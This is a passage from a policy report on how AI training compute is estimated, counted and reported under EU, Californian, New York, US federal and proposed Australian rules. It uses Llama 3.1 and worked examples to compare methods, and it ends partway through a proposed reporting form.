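Erben and colleagues compare this with a more detailed calculation that includes attention. They assume that about 95 per cent of the training used contexts of around 8,000 tokens and 5 per cent used 131,000. Their total is 4.06 × 10^25, a difference they put at about 6 per cent. The difference is small because long contexts, which take more compute per token, were rare. The total may still be slightly too high, because Meta lengthened the context in six stages and not all of the long-context training was at the full length.

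The token count is a little ambiguous. Meta's paper describes a main stage on 15.6 trillion tokens and then a long-context stage on about 800 billion. If the 800 billion are in addition to the 15.6 trillion, the simple formula gives 3.99 × 10^25.

For the hardware method, Meta's model card, reproduced in Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, lists 30.84 million hours on H100 chips, or 1.11 × 10^11 chip-seconds. At the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, the chips could have performed 1.10 × 10^26 FLOP in that time. Meta reports a utilisation of 43 per cent on 8,192 chips, 41 per cent on 16,384, and 38 per cent during training with the longest contexts, but does not say how many hours it spent in each setup. The table uses 41 per cent. The range of 38 to 43 per cent would give totals from 4.2 to 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

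| Method | Calculation | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, simple | 6 × parameters × tokens | 3.79 × 10^25 |
| Architecture, detailed | The same plus attention | 4.06 × 10^25 |
| Hardware, all chip-hours | 41 per cent of peak | 4.50 × 10^25 |
| Hardware, productive hours only | 41 per cent of peak for 90 per cent of the hours | 4.05 × 10^25 |
| Hardware, assumed utilisation | 50 per cent of peak, as in the Commission's examples | 5.49 × 10^25 |

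The hardware total is 19 per cent higher than the simple architecture total, probably mostly because of interruptions. Meta's utilisation figures describe the chips while they are training, but the hours on the model card appear to cover the whole period. In one 54-day stretch, faults and maintenance interrupted the run 466 times. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* states only that useful training took more than 90 per cent of the elapsed time. At exactly 90 per cent, the hardware total would be 4.05 × 10^25, almost the same as the detailed architecture total. At 95 per cent, it would be 4.28 × 10^25. The hours may also include fine-tuning, which Erben and colleagues estimate used about 1 per cent as much computation as pre-training.

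The two methods are not fully independent, so their close match is weaker evidence than it appears. To calculate MFU, an engineer takes the number of operations the model needs for one training step, which is derived from its architecture, and divides it by the number the chips could have performed in that time at peak speed. If the engineer averages MFU over the entire run, including pauses, the chips, hours and peak speed cancel out and the hardware method returns the architecture total. Comparing the methods can still reveal wrong chip-hours or a wrong number of tokens, but not a wrong number of operations per token. Detecting that error would require a direct measurement, such as from counters on the chip.

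Engineers also differ over how many operations the model needs. In its benchmarking notes for this model, Nvidia counts 2.17 × 10^16 operations for one sequence of 8,192 tokens. The simple formula gives 1.99 × 10^16, which is 8 per cent less. Nvidia's count includes attention, apparently over the whole context instead of only the half that comes before the average token. A run with an MFU of 41 per cent under the simple formula would have an MFU of almost 45 per cent under Nvidia's count.

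### How closely the methods agree

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models from a database kept by the research organisation Epoch AI, choosing those whose developers had disclosed the necessary details. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so some pairs were much further apart than Llama's. The R^2 of the comparison was 0.897, where 1 would mean that all the points lay on a straight line. This shows that both methods rank models in much the same order of size, but not that they agree on the total, since R^2 would still be 1 if one method always gave double the other.

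The study proposes that developers report both estimates and that the regulator use their geometric mean, the square root of their product. If one estimate is 1.4 times the other, the mean is about 18 per cent above the lower one. Double reporting is the most useful part of the proposal, because the regulator could see from a large gap where to ask questions. Taking the mean is less useful, because it can leave errors in the result. If the gap arises because the hardware total includes idle hours, for example, averaging would leave about half of the error in place, so the developer should correct the hours instead.

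The proposal also needs a correction because its main text uses the geometric mean, while the guidance in the study's annex uses the harmonic mean, which is always lower when the estimates differ. For estimates of 7.2 × 10^24 and 1.44 × 10^25 FLOP, the geometric mean is 1.02 × 10^25 and the harmonic mean is 9.6 × 10^24. Only the geometric mean is above the EU threshold.

The Commission requires only one estimate. Providers may use any method, as long as they judge the result to be accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure they report and document their assumptions and uncertainties. This margin makes sense for estimates that developers make before a run has finished, but it is narrower than the typical gap between the methods. When the two estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, both fall within the margin only if the developer reports the higher one. The lower estimate is 29 per cent below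 the higher, but the higher is 40 per cent above the lower.

Near a threshold, the margin can also make it unclear which legal obligations apply. A training run reported at 8 × 10^24 FLOP could have used up to 1.04 × 10^25. The annex does not explain what a developer in this position should do.

Compute estimates can differ widely depending on the method, as one of the Commission's examples shows. The developer of "Model H", a language model with one billion parameters, used 370,000 H100-hours, from which the annex calculates 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, assuming 50 per cent utilisation. The architecture method would give the same total only if the model had processed about 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as any other model in the annex. *UberWeb* applies the architecture method to Llama-3.2-1B, which also has one billion parameters, and gets 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP for 9 trillion tokens.

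The most likely explanations are that Model H ran at well under 50 per cent utilisation, or that its chip-hours include other work, such as running a larger model to produce its training data. The annex uses Model H and seven other models to justify a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which helps decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. A model like Llama-3.2-1B could fall on either side of this threshold, depending on the method used to measure its compute.

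### Recomputed activations

During the forward pass, chips store intermediate results, called activations, for use in the backward pass. These take up a lot of memory. To save space, developers can discard most of them and have the chips recalculate them when the backward pass needs them. In the extreme case, the chips repeat the entire forward pass, which adds two operations per parameter per token and raises the factor from 6 to 8.

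MFU leaves out these repeated operations, while hardware FLOPs utilisation includes them. A run that repeats the whole forward pass might have an MFU of 39 per cent and a hardware FLOPs utilisation of 52 per cent. Using the second figure in the hardware method would raise the total by one third, which is more than the Commission's error margin. A run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP would then be counted as 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP and cross the EU threshold.

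The Commission lets providers leave recomputation out, so MFU is the right figure to use under its rules. This is sensible because repeating a calculation to save memory does not make the model more capable. If recomputation counted, two identical models could have different totals only because one developer's chips had less memory. The drawback is that an inspector who measured the chips' activity directly would count all eight operations, and would have to know how the developer managed memory to recover the six. The issue hardly affects the Llama example, because Meta trained on sequences of 8,000 tokens without recomputing activations.

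### Precision

The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. Total processing performance, the US measure for chips, multiplies operations by their bit length, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one.

Suppose two developers each perform 2 × 10^25 operations on H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, one in 16-bit arithmetic and the other in 8-bit. The Commission's rule counts every operation equally, so both runs have the same total. The 16-bit run takes about 14 million chip-hours, while the 8-bit run takes 7 million because the chips work twice as fast at that precision. The US measure multiplies operations by bit length, which would give the 16-bit run twice the total of the 8-bit run. Weighting by bit length therefore reflects hardware use more closely than counting operations equally.

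Counting operations equally at every precision seems the better choice for a threshold on models. Erben and colleagues argue that a model trained in 32-bit arithmetic performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations. This is less certain to hold as developers move to 4 bits and below. With equal counting, a developer who switches to 8 bits will reach the threshold in half the time on the same number of chips.

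Precision still matters in the hardware method, because the peak speed and the utilisation figure must refer to the same number format. Meta's 41 per cent refers to the H100's 16-bit peak. Combining it with the 8-bit peak would give 9.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama, twice the correct result. If a run mixes precisions, or if several jobs share a chip, it may be impossible to tell which peak applies. In that case, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak for the smallest format in use, accepting that the total may be too high. A developer who has measured utilisation directly can avoid the problem by also reporting the exact peak figure used to calculate it. Any error in the peak then cancels out, because the same figure is used in both H and U.

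## Which computation counts towards the total?

The hardware and architecture methods give a total for the work a developer includes, but they don't determine which work to include. Besides the main training run, a developer may use older models to write training data, use another model to score the new one's answers, train versions that it later abandons, and run thousands of tests. Whether the computation for this work counts can determine which legal duties apply.

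The EU's AI Act sets its threshold of 10^25 FLOP for the "cumulative" amount of computation. A recital, an explanatory passage at the start of the Act, extends this to activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". These include pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, which is training material produced by an AI model.

Four documents try to define in more detail which computation counts. The European Commission set out its rules in the annex to its guidelines, and Erben and colleagues proposed different ones in their JRC study. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, issued the oldest, a short brief called *Measuring Training Compute*, in May 2024. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) wrote *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* partly in reply to the brief, which they think would create loopholes.

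### The four sets of rules

The European Commission tells providers to count all computation that has contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. If a developer trains on synthetic data that is not public, the computation used to generate the data counts, including computation spent on samples that the developer discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The computation for all 100 counts because the developer needed them to find the best 10.

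Providers may leave out public synthetic data, purely diagnostic tests, and work that helps only through what people learn from it, such as research into more efficient training. They may also leave out the training of certain helper models, such as teacher models and reward models. In distillation, a model learns to imitate a teacher model's outputs. In reinforcement learning, a reward model scores a model's many attempts at a task, and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well.

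This broad count applies to the 10^25 FLOP threshold. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only computation that directly contributes to parameter updates. It uses this narrower count, for instance, to test whether a model passes 10^23 FLOP and is probably general-purpose, so the same model can have two official totals.

Erben and colleagues classify an operation by how it is connected to the model rather than by its purpose. Under their rule R1, an operation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. R2 requires the two estimates discussed earlier, and R3 exempts minor items.

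The test has been applied to AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for a good move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while learning from that move took about 10^11. The search counts because it started from the program's current skill and its results would have been much less useful for training a different program. Counting only the learning step would have missed more than 99 per cent of the computation. Generating ordinary synthetic data does not count, because any other model could train on that data.

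The Frontier Model Forum's brief covers fewer cases and does not address synthetic data, distillation or rollouts. It excludes discarded versions and recomputed activations from the total, and it accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5 per cent, such as ignoring small steps like normalisation. If a developer combines several independently trained models and trains the result further, all of their computation counts. Models that only work side by side, such as a chat model and a separate safety filter, have separate totals.

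Casper and colleagues would count almost everything that a project uses, including data preparation, teacher models, tests and abandoned versions. They would even count multiplications by zero if the chip performs them. Their two exemptions are for open resources that the developer obtains free from others, and for activities that only reduce risks to society without making the model more capable, such as removing child sexual abuse material from training data.

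The table compares the four, and a few of its entries are inferences from a general rule. For instance, the Commission does not mention rollouts, but they are private model outputs that improve the model.

| Activity | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private synthetic data | Counts, with discarded samples | Does not count if other models could use it | Not covered | Counts, even if the developer bought it |
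| Public synthetic data | Does not count | Does not count | Not covered | Does not count if others released it free; the developer's own recent releases may count |
| Reinforcement-learning rollouts | Count | Count | Not covered | Count |
| Distillation | Training the teacher does not count; generating its private outputs does | Training a fixed teacher does not count; running it does | Not covered | Both count, unless the teacher is a free open model |
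| Reward models | Training them does not count | Training a fixed one does not count; running it does | Not covered | Count |
| Merged models | All training behind the combined weights counts | A shared base counts once, plus each model's own further training | All training counts if the developer trains the combination further | Count, except free open models |
| Failed experiments | Do not count | Do not count | Do not count | Count |
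| Evaluations | Do not count if purely diagnostic | Do not count | Not covered | Count, except tests done only to reduce risks to society |

### One model, several totals

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 12 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, this takes 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

Some of the training data is synthetic and private, and generating it took another 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating a token requires only a forward pass, or about two operations per parameter, so with that much computation a model of the same size could generate 10 trillion tokens. If the developer kept one token in ten, a trillion of the 12 trillion training tokens would be synthetic. Finally, the developer spent 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP on reinforcement learning.

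| Rules | What counts | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | All three items | 1.07 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Erben and colleagues, R1 | Pre-training and reinforcement learning | 8.7 × 10^24 | No |
| Erben and colleagues, R1 and R3 | Pre-training | 7.2 × 10^24 | No |
| Frontier Model Forum | Pre-training and reinforcement learning; synthetic data unclear | 8.7 × 10^24 or 1.07 × 10^25 | Unclear |
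| Casper and colleagues | All three items, plus abandoned versions and tests | More than 1.07 × 10^25 | Yes |

If the developer had also used 3 × 10^24 FLOP on abandoned versions and tests, the last total would be 1.37 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 1.9 times the lowest total in the table, for the same model. The hardware and architecture methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, so in this case the choice of what to count affects the total more than the choice of method.

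### The 20 per cent exemption

Under R3, developers don't have to track items in detail if together they take less than 20 per cent of total training compute. They only have to certify that the items stay below that limit, although the regulator can ask for a full count of any technique it considers risky. In the example, reinforcement learning makes up 17 per cent of the 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP that count under R1, so the developer could declare only the pre-training.

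This makes no legal difference here, because the model was already below the EU threshold, but it would if a regulator combined R3 with the Commission's broader count. Synthetic data makes up 19 per cent of the 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP, and reinforcement learning makes up 14 per cent. The developer could not leave out both, but leaving out either would bring the total below 10^25. In general, the exemption could raise the effective threshold to almost 1.25 × 10^25.

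Erben and colleagues want to spare developers from tracking many small items. Their figure of 20 per cent is rounded up from the error that remains after averaging the two estimates, about 18 per cent. They also argue that a small omission hardly matters because thresholds work on the scale of factors of ten. That is reasonable for a model far from the threshold. But leaving items out always lowers the total, whereas measurement errors can go in either direction.

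The exemption is also large enough to leave out a whole stage of development. DeepSeek used about 20 per cent of the computation for R1, its reasoning model, on training after pre-training, and Erben and colleagues themselves observe that this stage improved the model far more than its share of the computation would suggest. A developer has to know roughly how much computation its minor items use before it can certify that they stay below 20 per cent, so adding that rough estimate to the total would be simpler and safer. The Forum's limit of 5 per cent would not allow either omission in the example.

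### Why synthetic data is the hardest case

Synthetic data can make a model much more capable. Erben and colleagues cite a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose score on a school mathematics test rose from 45 to 68 per cent after fine-tuning on such data, which took about 2 per cent of the original training compute. The European Commission therefore has a good reason to count synthetic data generation, and the recital also names it.

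Erben and colleagues acknowledge the conflict with the recital, but their objection is mainly practical. An auditor examining a dataset may be unable to tell which parts a model wrote, let alone how much computation that model used. UltraFeedback, a public dataset for teaching models human preferences, contains answers from 17 models, and the developers of many of them have not disclosed their computation. The computation per retained sample also depends on how strictly the developer filters, since it might keep one answer in 10 or one in 100. They add that a company that generates its own synthetic data should not get a higher total than one that buys the same data from a supplier.

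The Commission's rule solves the filtering problem, because a developer that counts the computation for every sample doesn't need a fixed figure per sample. The rule works less well for purchased data, which is private and so seems to count, because the buyer may not know how much computation went into it. Casper and colleagues would let the buyer estimate the amount from the price and the market value of computation, and would add a separate threshold for development cost. Machine-written data is cheap but takes a lot of computation, while human-written data is expensive and takes none. A developer that switches between them to stay below one threshold may therefore cross the other.

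The exclusion of public synthetic data leaves a bigger gap. The Commission excludes this data because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public material, but the exclusion applies even if the developer published the data itself. If the developer in the example released its synthetic data, its total would fall from 1.07 × 10^25 to 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP, although the model would be the same. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators keep counting resources that the same developer released shortly before the project began, for instance within six months. The Commission should adopt a similar condition, because developers know what they have published.

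### Teachers, failed experiments and safety work

Distillation can move most of the computation out of the final training run. Casper and colleagues point to DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. This figure left out the cost of R1, the stronger model from which V3 had learned. Suppose a developer spends 10^24 FLOP on training a small model and 5 × 10^25 FLOP on training its teacher. Under the Commission's rule, the small model stays far below the EU threshold unless generating the teacher's outputs took a very large amount of computation. Under Casper and colleagues' rule, its total is 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

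One reason to leave out the teacher model's computation is that the teacher may train dozens of smaller models, and the full amount would be added to each one's total. The case for including it is strongest when the developer never releases the teacher, because the computation might not appear in any other report.

Erben and colleagues are slightly inconsistent about distillation. They list a teacher model's "soft labels", its probabilities for each possible answer, among the inputs that count because they depend on the model in training. But a fixed teacher gives the same probabilities for the same text whichever model is learning from them, so a developer could store and reuse them. They accept in the study's annex that distillation needs separate treatment.

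Three of the four documents leave out failed experiments. Erben and colleagues compare them to earlier research, which benefits the whole field and does not go directly into the final parameters. The comparison is convincing for an experiment that only taught the engineers something, but less so when a developer trains ten versions and releases the best. The European Commission counts the computation spent on 90 discarded samples because they were necessary for finding the best 10, and the same reasoning seems to apply to the nine discarded models.

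A broad count is also easier to audit. If all the work on a project counts, an auditor can start from the total chip-hours and ask the developer to justify each deduction. If only some of it counts, the auditor has to establish the purpose of individual jobs, and the developer has a reason to label as much as possible "research" or "evaluation". However, a broad count is harder to apply when projects share research. An experiment that helped three models could count in full towards all three, in full towards only one, or by a third towards each. Casper and colleagues accept that there will be grey areas, and would require an itemised account with reasons for every estimate and exemption. A regulator could use that account to calculate the total under any of the four sets of rules.

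Casper and colleagues propose exempting safety work for a different reason, which is to avoid discouraging developers from making their models safer. Erben and colleagues advise against such exemptions because many safety techniques also improve capabilities, and it is hard to separate the two. Their argument is stronger. They roughly estimate that supervised fine-tuning, or training on example answers, took only about 1 per cent as much computation as pre-training for Llama 3.1 405B, so counting the examples that teach a model to refuse criminal requests would rarely push it over a threshold.

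### Models that another company modifies

The European Commission treats everything a developer does to its own model after the large pre-training run starts as part of the same model, even after release. A model trained with 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP therefore crosses the EU threshold if its developer adds another 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training a year later. The draft guidelines had allowed for the possibility that a developer's own changes could create a new model, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final versions by the law firm Orrick. Under the final text, a developer cannot restart the compute count by renaming an update.

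A different company that modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Using more than a third of the original training compute is an indication of such a change. The example model's training compute was 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold is about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that continued to train all 100 billion parameters would need almost 6 trillion tokens to reach it, half as many as in the original run. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission therefore expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

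The Commission chose a relative limit because training a large model on a given amount of new data takes more computation than training a small model on the same amount. A fixed limit would have treated the same modification differently depending on the model's size. The Commission also reasons that the original developer can't be expected to foresee how such a large change would affect systemic risk.

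A modifier that neither knows the original total nor can estimate it should use a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not. For a model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the true limit would be 3 × 10^24, about 90 times the lower substitute. If that model had 100 billion parameters, the modifier would reach the substitute limit after training on about 56 billion tokens. Companies that build on other developers' models therefore have good reason to ask for the training total.

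The criterion also leaves a gap just below the EU threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another trains it further with 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but the second company has used 22 per cent of the original amount, so it would not normally become a provider. If the first company had done the same extra training, its model would have crossed the threshold.

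A limit based on computation can miss important changes, as the mathematics example shows. Casper and colleagues also warn that modest further development can substantially alter a highly capable model. They mention that SB 1047, a California bill the governor vetoed in 2024, had a secondary threshold for further work on models already covered, but they make no recommendation of their own.

### California's definition

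SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. According to the statutory text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, the total includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, likewise describes the count as pre-training plus later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

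The definition does not mention synthetic data, teacher models, reward models or failed experiments. If every figure in the worked example were ten times larger, pre-training and reinforcement learning would total 8.7 × 10^25 operations, below the Californian threshold. Adding the synthetic data would bring the total to 1.07 × 10^26, above it. It is unclear from the wording which total is right.

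California also treats modifiers differently from the EU. A "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold, so a small firm that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model is not covered. But suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and a second adds 4 × 10^25. The second company would become a provider under the EU criterion because it used 44 per cent of the original amount. In California, neither company appears to qualify as a frontier developer, although the model's total of 1.3 × 10^26 operations exceeds the threshold.

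The California Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and may recommend changes, according to the National Law Review. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered. Legislators replaced this power with the department's annual report, according to a California State Assembly analysis, so changing how California counts computation will probably require a new law. The Commission can revise its list of exclusions by amending its guidelines.

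## What must developers report about a training run?

The European Union and several American states regulate developers of large AI models. The EU, California and New York all use training compute to decide which models or companies their laws cover, but only the EU requires developers to report the figure. A developer in California must determine whether its model took more than 10^26 operations to train, but does not have to report the number.

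### Notifying the European Commission

In the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, *Article 51* still sets the threshold for systemic risk at 10^25 FLOP after the Digital Omnibus amendments, which took effect in July 2026. The Commission must change the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of technical ways to enforce such rules, reports that Erben and colleagues have recommended raising it to 10^26 FLOP.

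Under *Article 52* of the same edition, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it. Developers usually know this in advance, so the Commission's guidelines call for them to estimate the cumulative compute before the large pre-training run begins. For example, a developer that decides on 1 March to train a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission by 15 March, even if training doesn't start until 1 May.

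A developer that expects to use 8 × 10^24 FLOP doesn't have to notify anyone, but it should monitor its compute use throughout the model's life. If it later plans enough fine-tuning to pass 10^25 FLOP, the two-week notification period starts when it knows the model will cross the threshold.

The notification should include the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and a description of the method, including any approximations. Two significant figures suggest more accuracy than the Commission requires. It accepts an error of 30 per cent, so the true value in this example could be anywhere from 1.6 to 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP. Developers must document the uncertainties, but the guidelines don't list an error range among the contents of the notification. The guidelines should add one, since it would take only one more line.

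A developer can argue in its notification that the model doesn't pose systemic risk despite its size. It then has to show that the model falls short of the most advanced ones, for instance with actual or forecast test results. The Commission strongly advises including the architecture, the number of parameters and the amount of training data too, so a company that contests the classification will probably reveal more than one that accepts it. The Commission doesn't accept safety measures as an argument, because it considers them a way to manage the risk rather than evidence that there is none. The developer's duties continue while the Commission considers the case.

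The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. The public will usually be able to infer that a listed model's training compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP, but not by how much. If a developer fails to notify the Commission about a model, the Commission can classify the model as having systemic risk on its own initiative and fine the developer.

### The Model Documentation Form

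Providers of smaller general-purpose models don't have to notify the Commission, but they must keep technical documentation unless the model is open-source. That exemption doesn't cover open-source models with systemic risk. Annex XI to the Act lists what the documentation must contain, including the computation used for training, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. Providers keep the documentation up to date and supply it only on request, either to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, or to national authorities.

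The *Model Documentation Form*, part of a voluntary code of practice, turns the annex's requirements into a set of fields to fill in, with a different level of detail for each group of readers. Companies that don't follow the code must show in another way that they comply, and the European Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information.

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Companies that build on the model |
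|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | At least two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Training time | Days elapsed, and chip-days for each type of chip, to at least one significant figure | One of four ranges | Nothing |
| Number of parameters | At least two significant figures | One of eight ranges | One of eight ranges |
| Size of the training data | At least two significant figures | At least one significant figure | Nothing |
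| Energy used for training | At least two significant figures | At least two significant figures | Nothing |
| Method of measuring compute | Description | Description | Nothing |

Rounding the compute figure is a sensible way to protect trade secrets, but reporting energy use partly defeats it. Suppose a developer reports to a national authority that training a model took about 10^26 FLOP and 220,000 megawatt-hours. An official might guess that the developer used H100s at 40 per cent utilisation and that each chip, including its share of the building's power use, drew one kilowatt. The official could then estimate from the energy figure that training took about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. This estimate may be wrong, but it is probably more informative than the rounded total.

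The AI Office can check a reported total fairly well with the architecture method. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the form would show about 4.1 × 10^11 parameters and 1.6 × 10^13 tokens. Multiplying these together and then by six gives 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, close to Meta's own figure of 3.8 × 10^25. The form is less useful for the hardware method. Meta's 30.84 million chip-hours equal 1.285 million chip-days, which the form allows Meta to round to 1 × 10^6. At 41 per cent utilisation, the rounded figure gives 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, while the exact figure gives 4.5 × 10^25. The form also has no field for utilisation, so an official would have to find it in the description of the method or ask for it.

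Even the architecture check can fail, because the form records the size of the dataset and not the number of tokens the model processed. The Commission's guidelines describe a model that went through its data 164 times. An official who used the size of the dataset would underestimate that model's compute by a factor of 164, unless the developer mentioned the repeats elsewhere. For mixture-of-experts models, officials would overestimate the compute, because the form records all the parameters and not just the active ones.

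The Commission could fix these problems by adopting a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation, on methods of measurement. Until it does, developers describe their own methods. They may enter "N/A" for energy if a cloud or hardware company has not given them the information they need, but they have to state what is missing. This is fair to developers that rent their chips, but it gives the cloud company no reason to supply the data.

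### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. For models that were on the market before August 2025, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

*Article 101* allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The limit is therefore €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The European Commission can also fine a company for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request for information. Under *Article 91*, such a request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required and the deadline. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers where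 these are not enough.

The Commission sent its first formal requests within a month. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August and describes two sets. One dealt with safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies contacted, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

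Neither Borak nor Mondaq mentions any questions about compute totals, so there is little public evidence of how accurate the notified figures are. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical way to check them.

### Executive Order 14110 and the quarterly reports

The United States came close to having a federal reporting system under Executive Order 14110. The order set a threshold of 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, because such models could pose biological risks at a much smaller scale. Developers had to tell the federal government about their training plans, who owned the model's weights and how they were protected, and the results of safety tests.

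The order also required anyone who acquired or possessed a cluster to report its location and total computing power if the cluster exceeded 10^20 operations per second and its internal network links were faster than 100 gigabits per second. It did not expressly require developers to report how much computation they used to train a model.

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed turning these duties into quarterly reports. A company would have notified the bureau if it had done a training run above 10^26 operations that quarter or planned one within six months. Similar rules would have applied to large clusters. The bureau would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The bureau also specified that a cluster's speed should exclude sparsity, which would have prevented companies from disagreeing about which peak figure to use.

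President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had issued a final rule, and the quarterly reporting system never started. Ansari thinks the order showed that such reporting was administratively workable, but the evidence for regular reporting is weaker than this suggests. Ansari also accepts that nobody had tested how accurate the reporting would be if a company were dishonest.

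### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It places more duties on "large frontier developers", those that together with their affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million.

All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large frontier developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally every three months, or on another agreed schedule. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Attorney General can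 seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large frontier developers.

The final version of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law and has the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations. The state is setting up an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee the developers.

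Using compute only as a trigger protects trade secrets and reduces paperwork, but it makes mistakes hard to notice. A developer that counts 9.5 × 10^25 operations and concludes that the law doesn't cover it submits nothing, so the state never sees the calculation. If the developer has left out some synthetic data, the correct total might be above the threshold. A state could reduce this problem with little added burden by requiring developers to keep a dated calculation for any model above, say, half the threshold, and to produce it on request.

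### Australia's proposal

On 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced that it would legislate for "frontier AI" companies operating in the country. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists planned duties including security controls, independent evaluations, rapid notification of incidents and published safety frameworks. A new regulator would enforce them with "significant penalties". The government announced the plan the same day it released a review of an incident in which OpenAI agents had infiltrated a government health website.

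The government has not set a threshold, a starting date or the size of the penalties. Piper Alderman, an Australian law firm, says the definition of a frontier company could depend on compute, capability, revenue or something else. If the government chooses compute, it will have to decide which operations count. Copying California's figure of 10^26 operations without a counting rule would leave the same uncertainty about synthetic data.

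The table compares these rules. Only the two EU duties require a developer to disclose a model's total training compute.

| Rule | Trigger | Timing | Recipient | Content | Publicity | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification | More than 10^25 FLOP | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold or knowing that the model will | European Commission | Compute total and method | Name of the model on a public list | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
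| EU documentation | General-purpose model, usually above 10^23 FLOP | Kept up to date; supplied on request | AI Office and national authorities | Compute, time, energy, data and design | Confidential | Same |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | At release; quarterly for internal risks; 15 days for incidents | Public and Office of Emergency Services | Safety framework, risk summaries and incidents | Frameworks and release reports public, with redactions | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
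| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | More than 10^26 operations, for large developers | 72 hours for incidents | Public and state authorities | Similar to California | Safety framework public, with redactions | $1 million, then $3 million |
| US Executive Order 14110, revoked | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological data; clusters above 10^20 operations per second | Ongoing; quarterly under the 2024 proposal | Federal government | Training plans, security and tests; speed and location of clusters | Not public | None in the order itself |
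| Australian proposal | Undecided | "Rapidly" for incidents | Australian government | Safety framework, evaluations and incidents | Safety framework public | Undecided |

### A complete reporting form

The EU's form doesn't give a regulator enough information to compare training runs. The form below adds the missing fields, with an imaginary run on 100,000 H100s as an example.

| Field | Example entry | In the EU form? | Reason |
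|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of the run | Main pre-training run of Model X, with a unique number | Model only | A model can come from several runs, and a number prevents double counting. |
| Hardware | 100,000 H100 SXM; dense 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s each | Type of chip only | The peak must match the precision of the run. |
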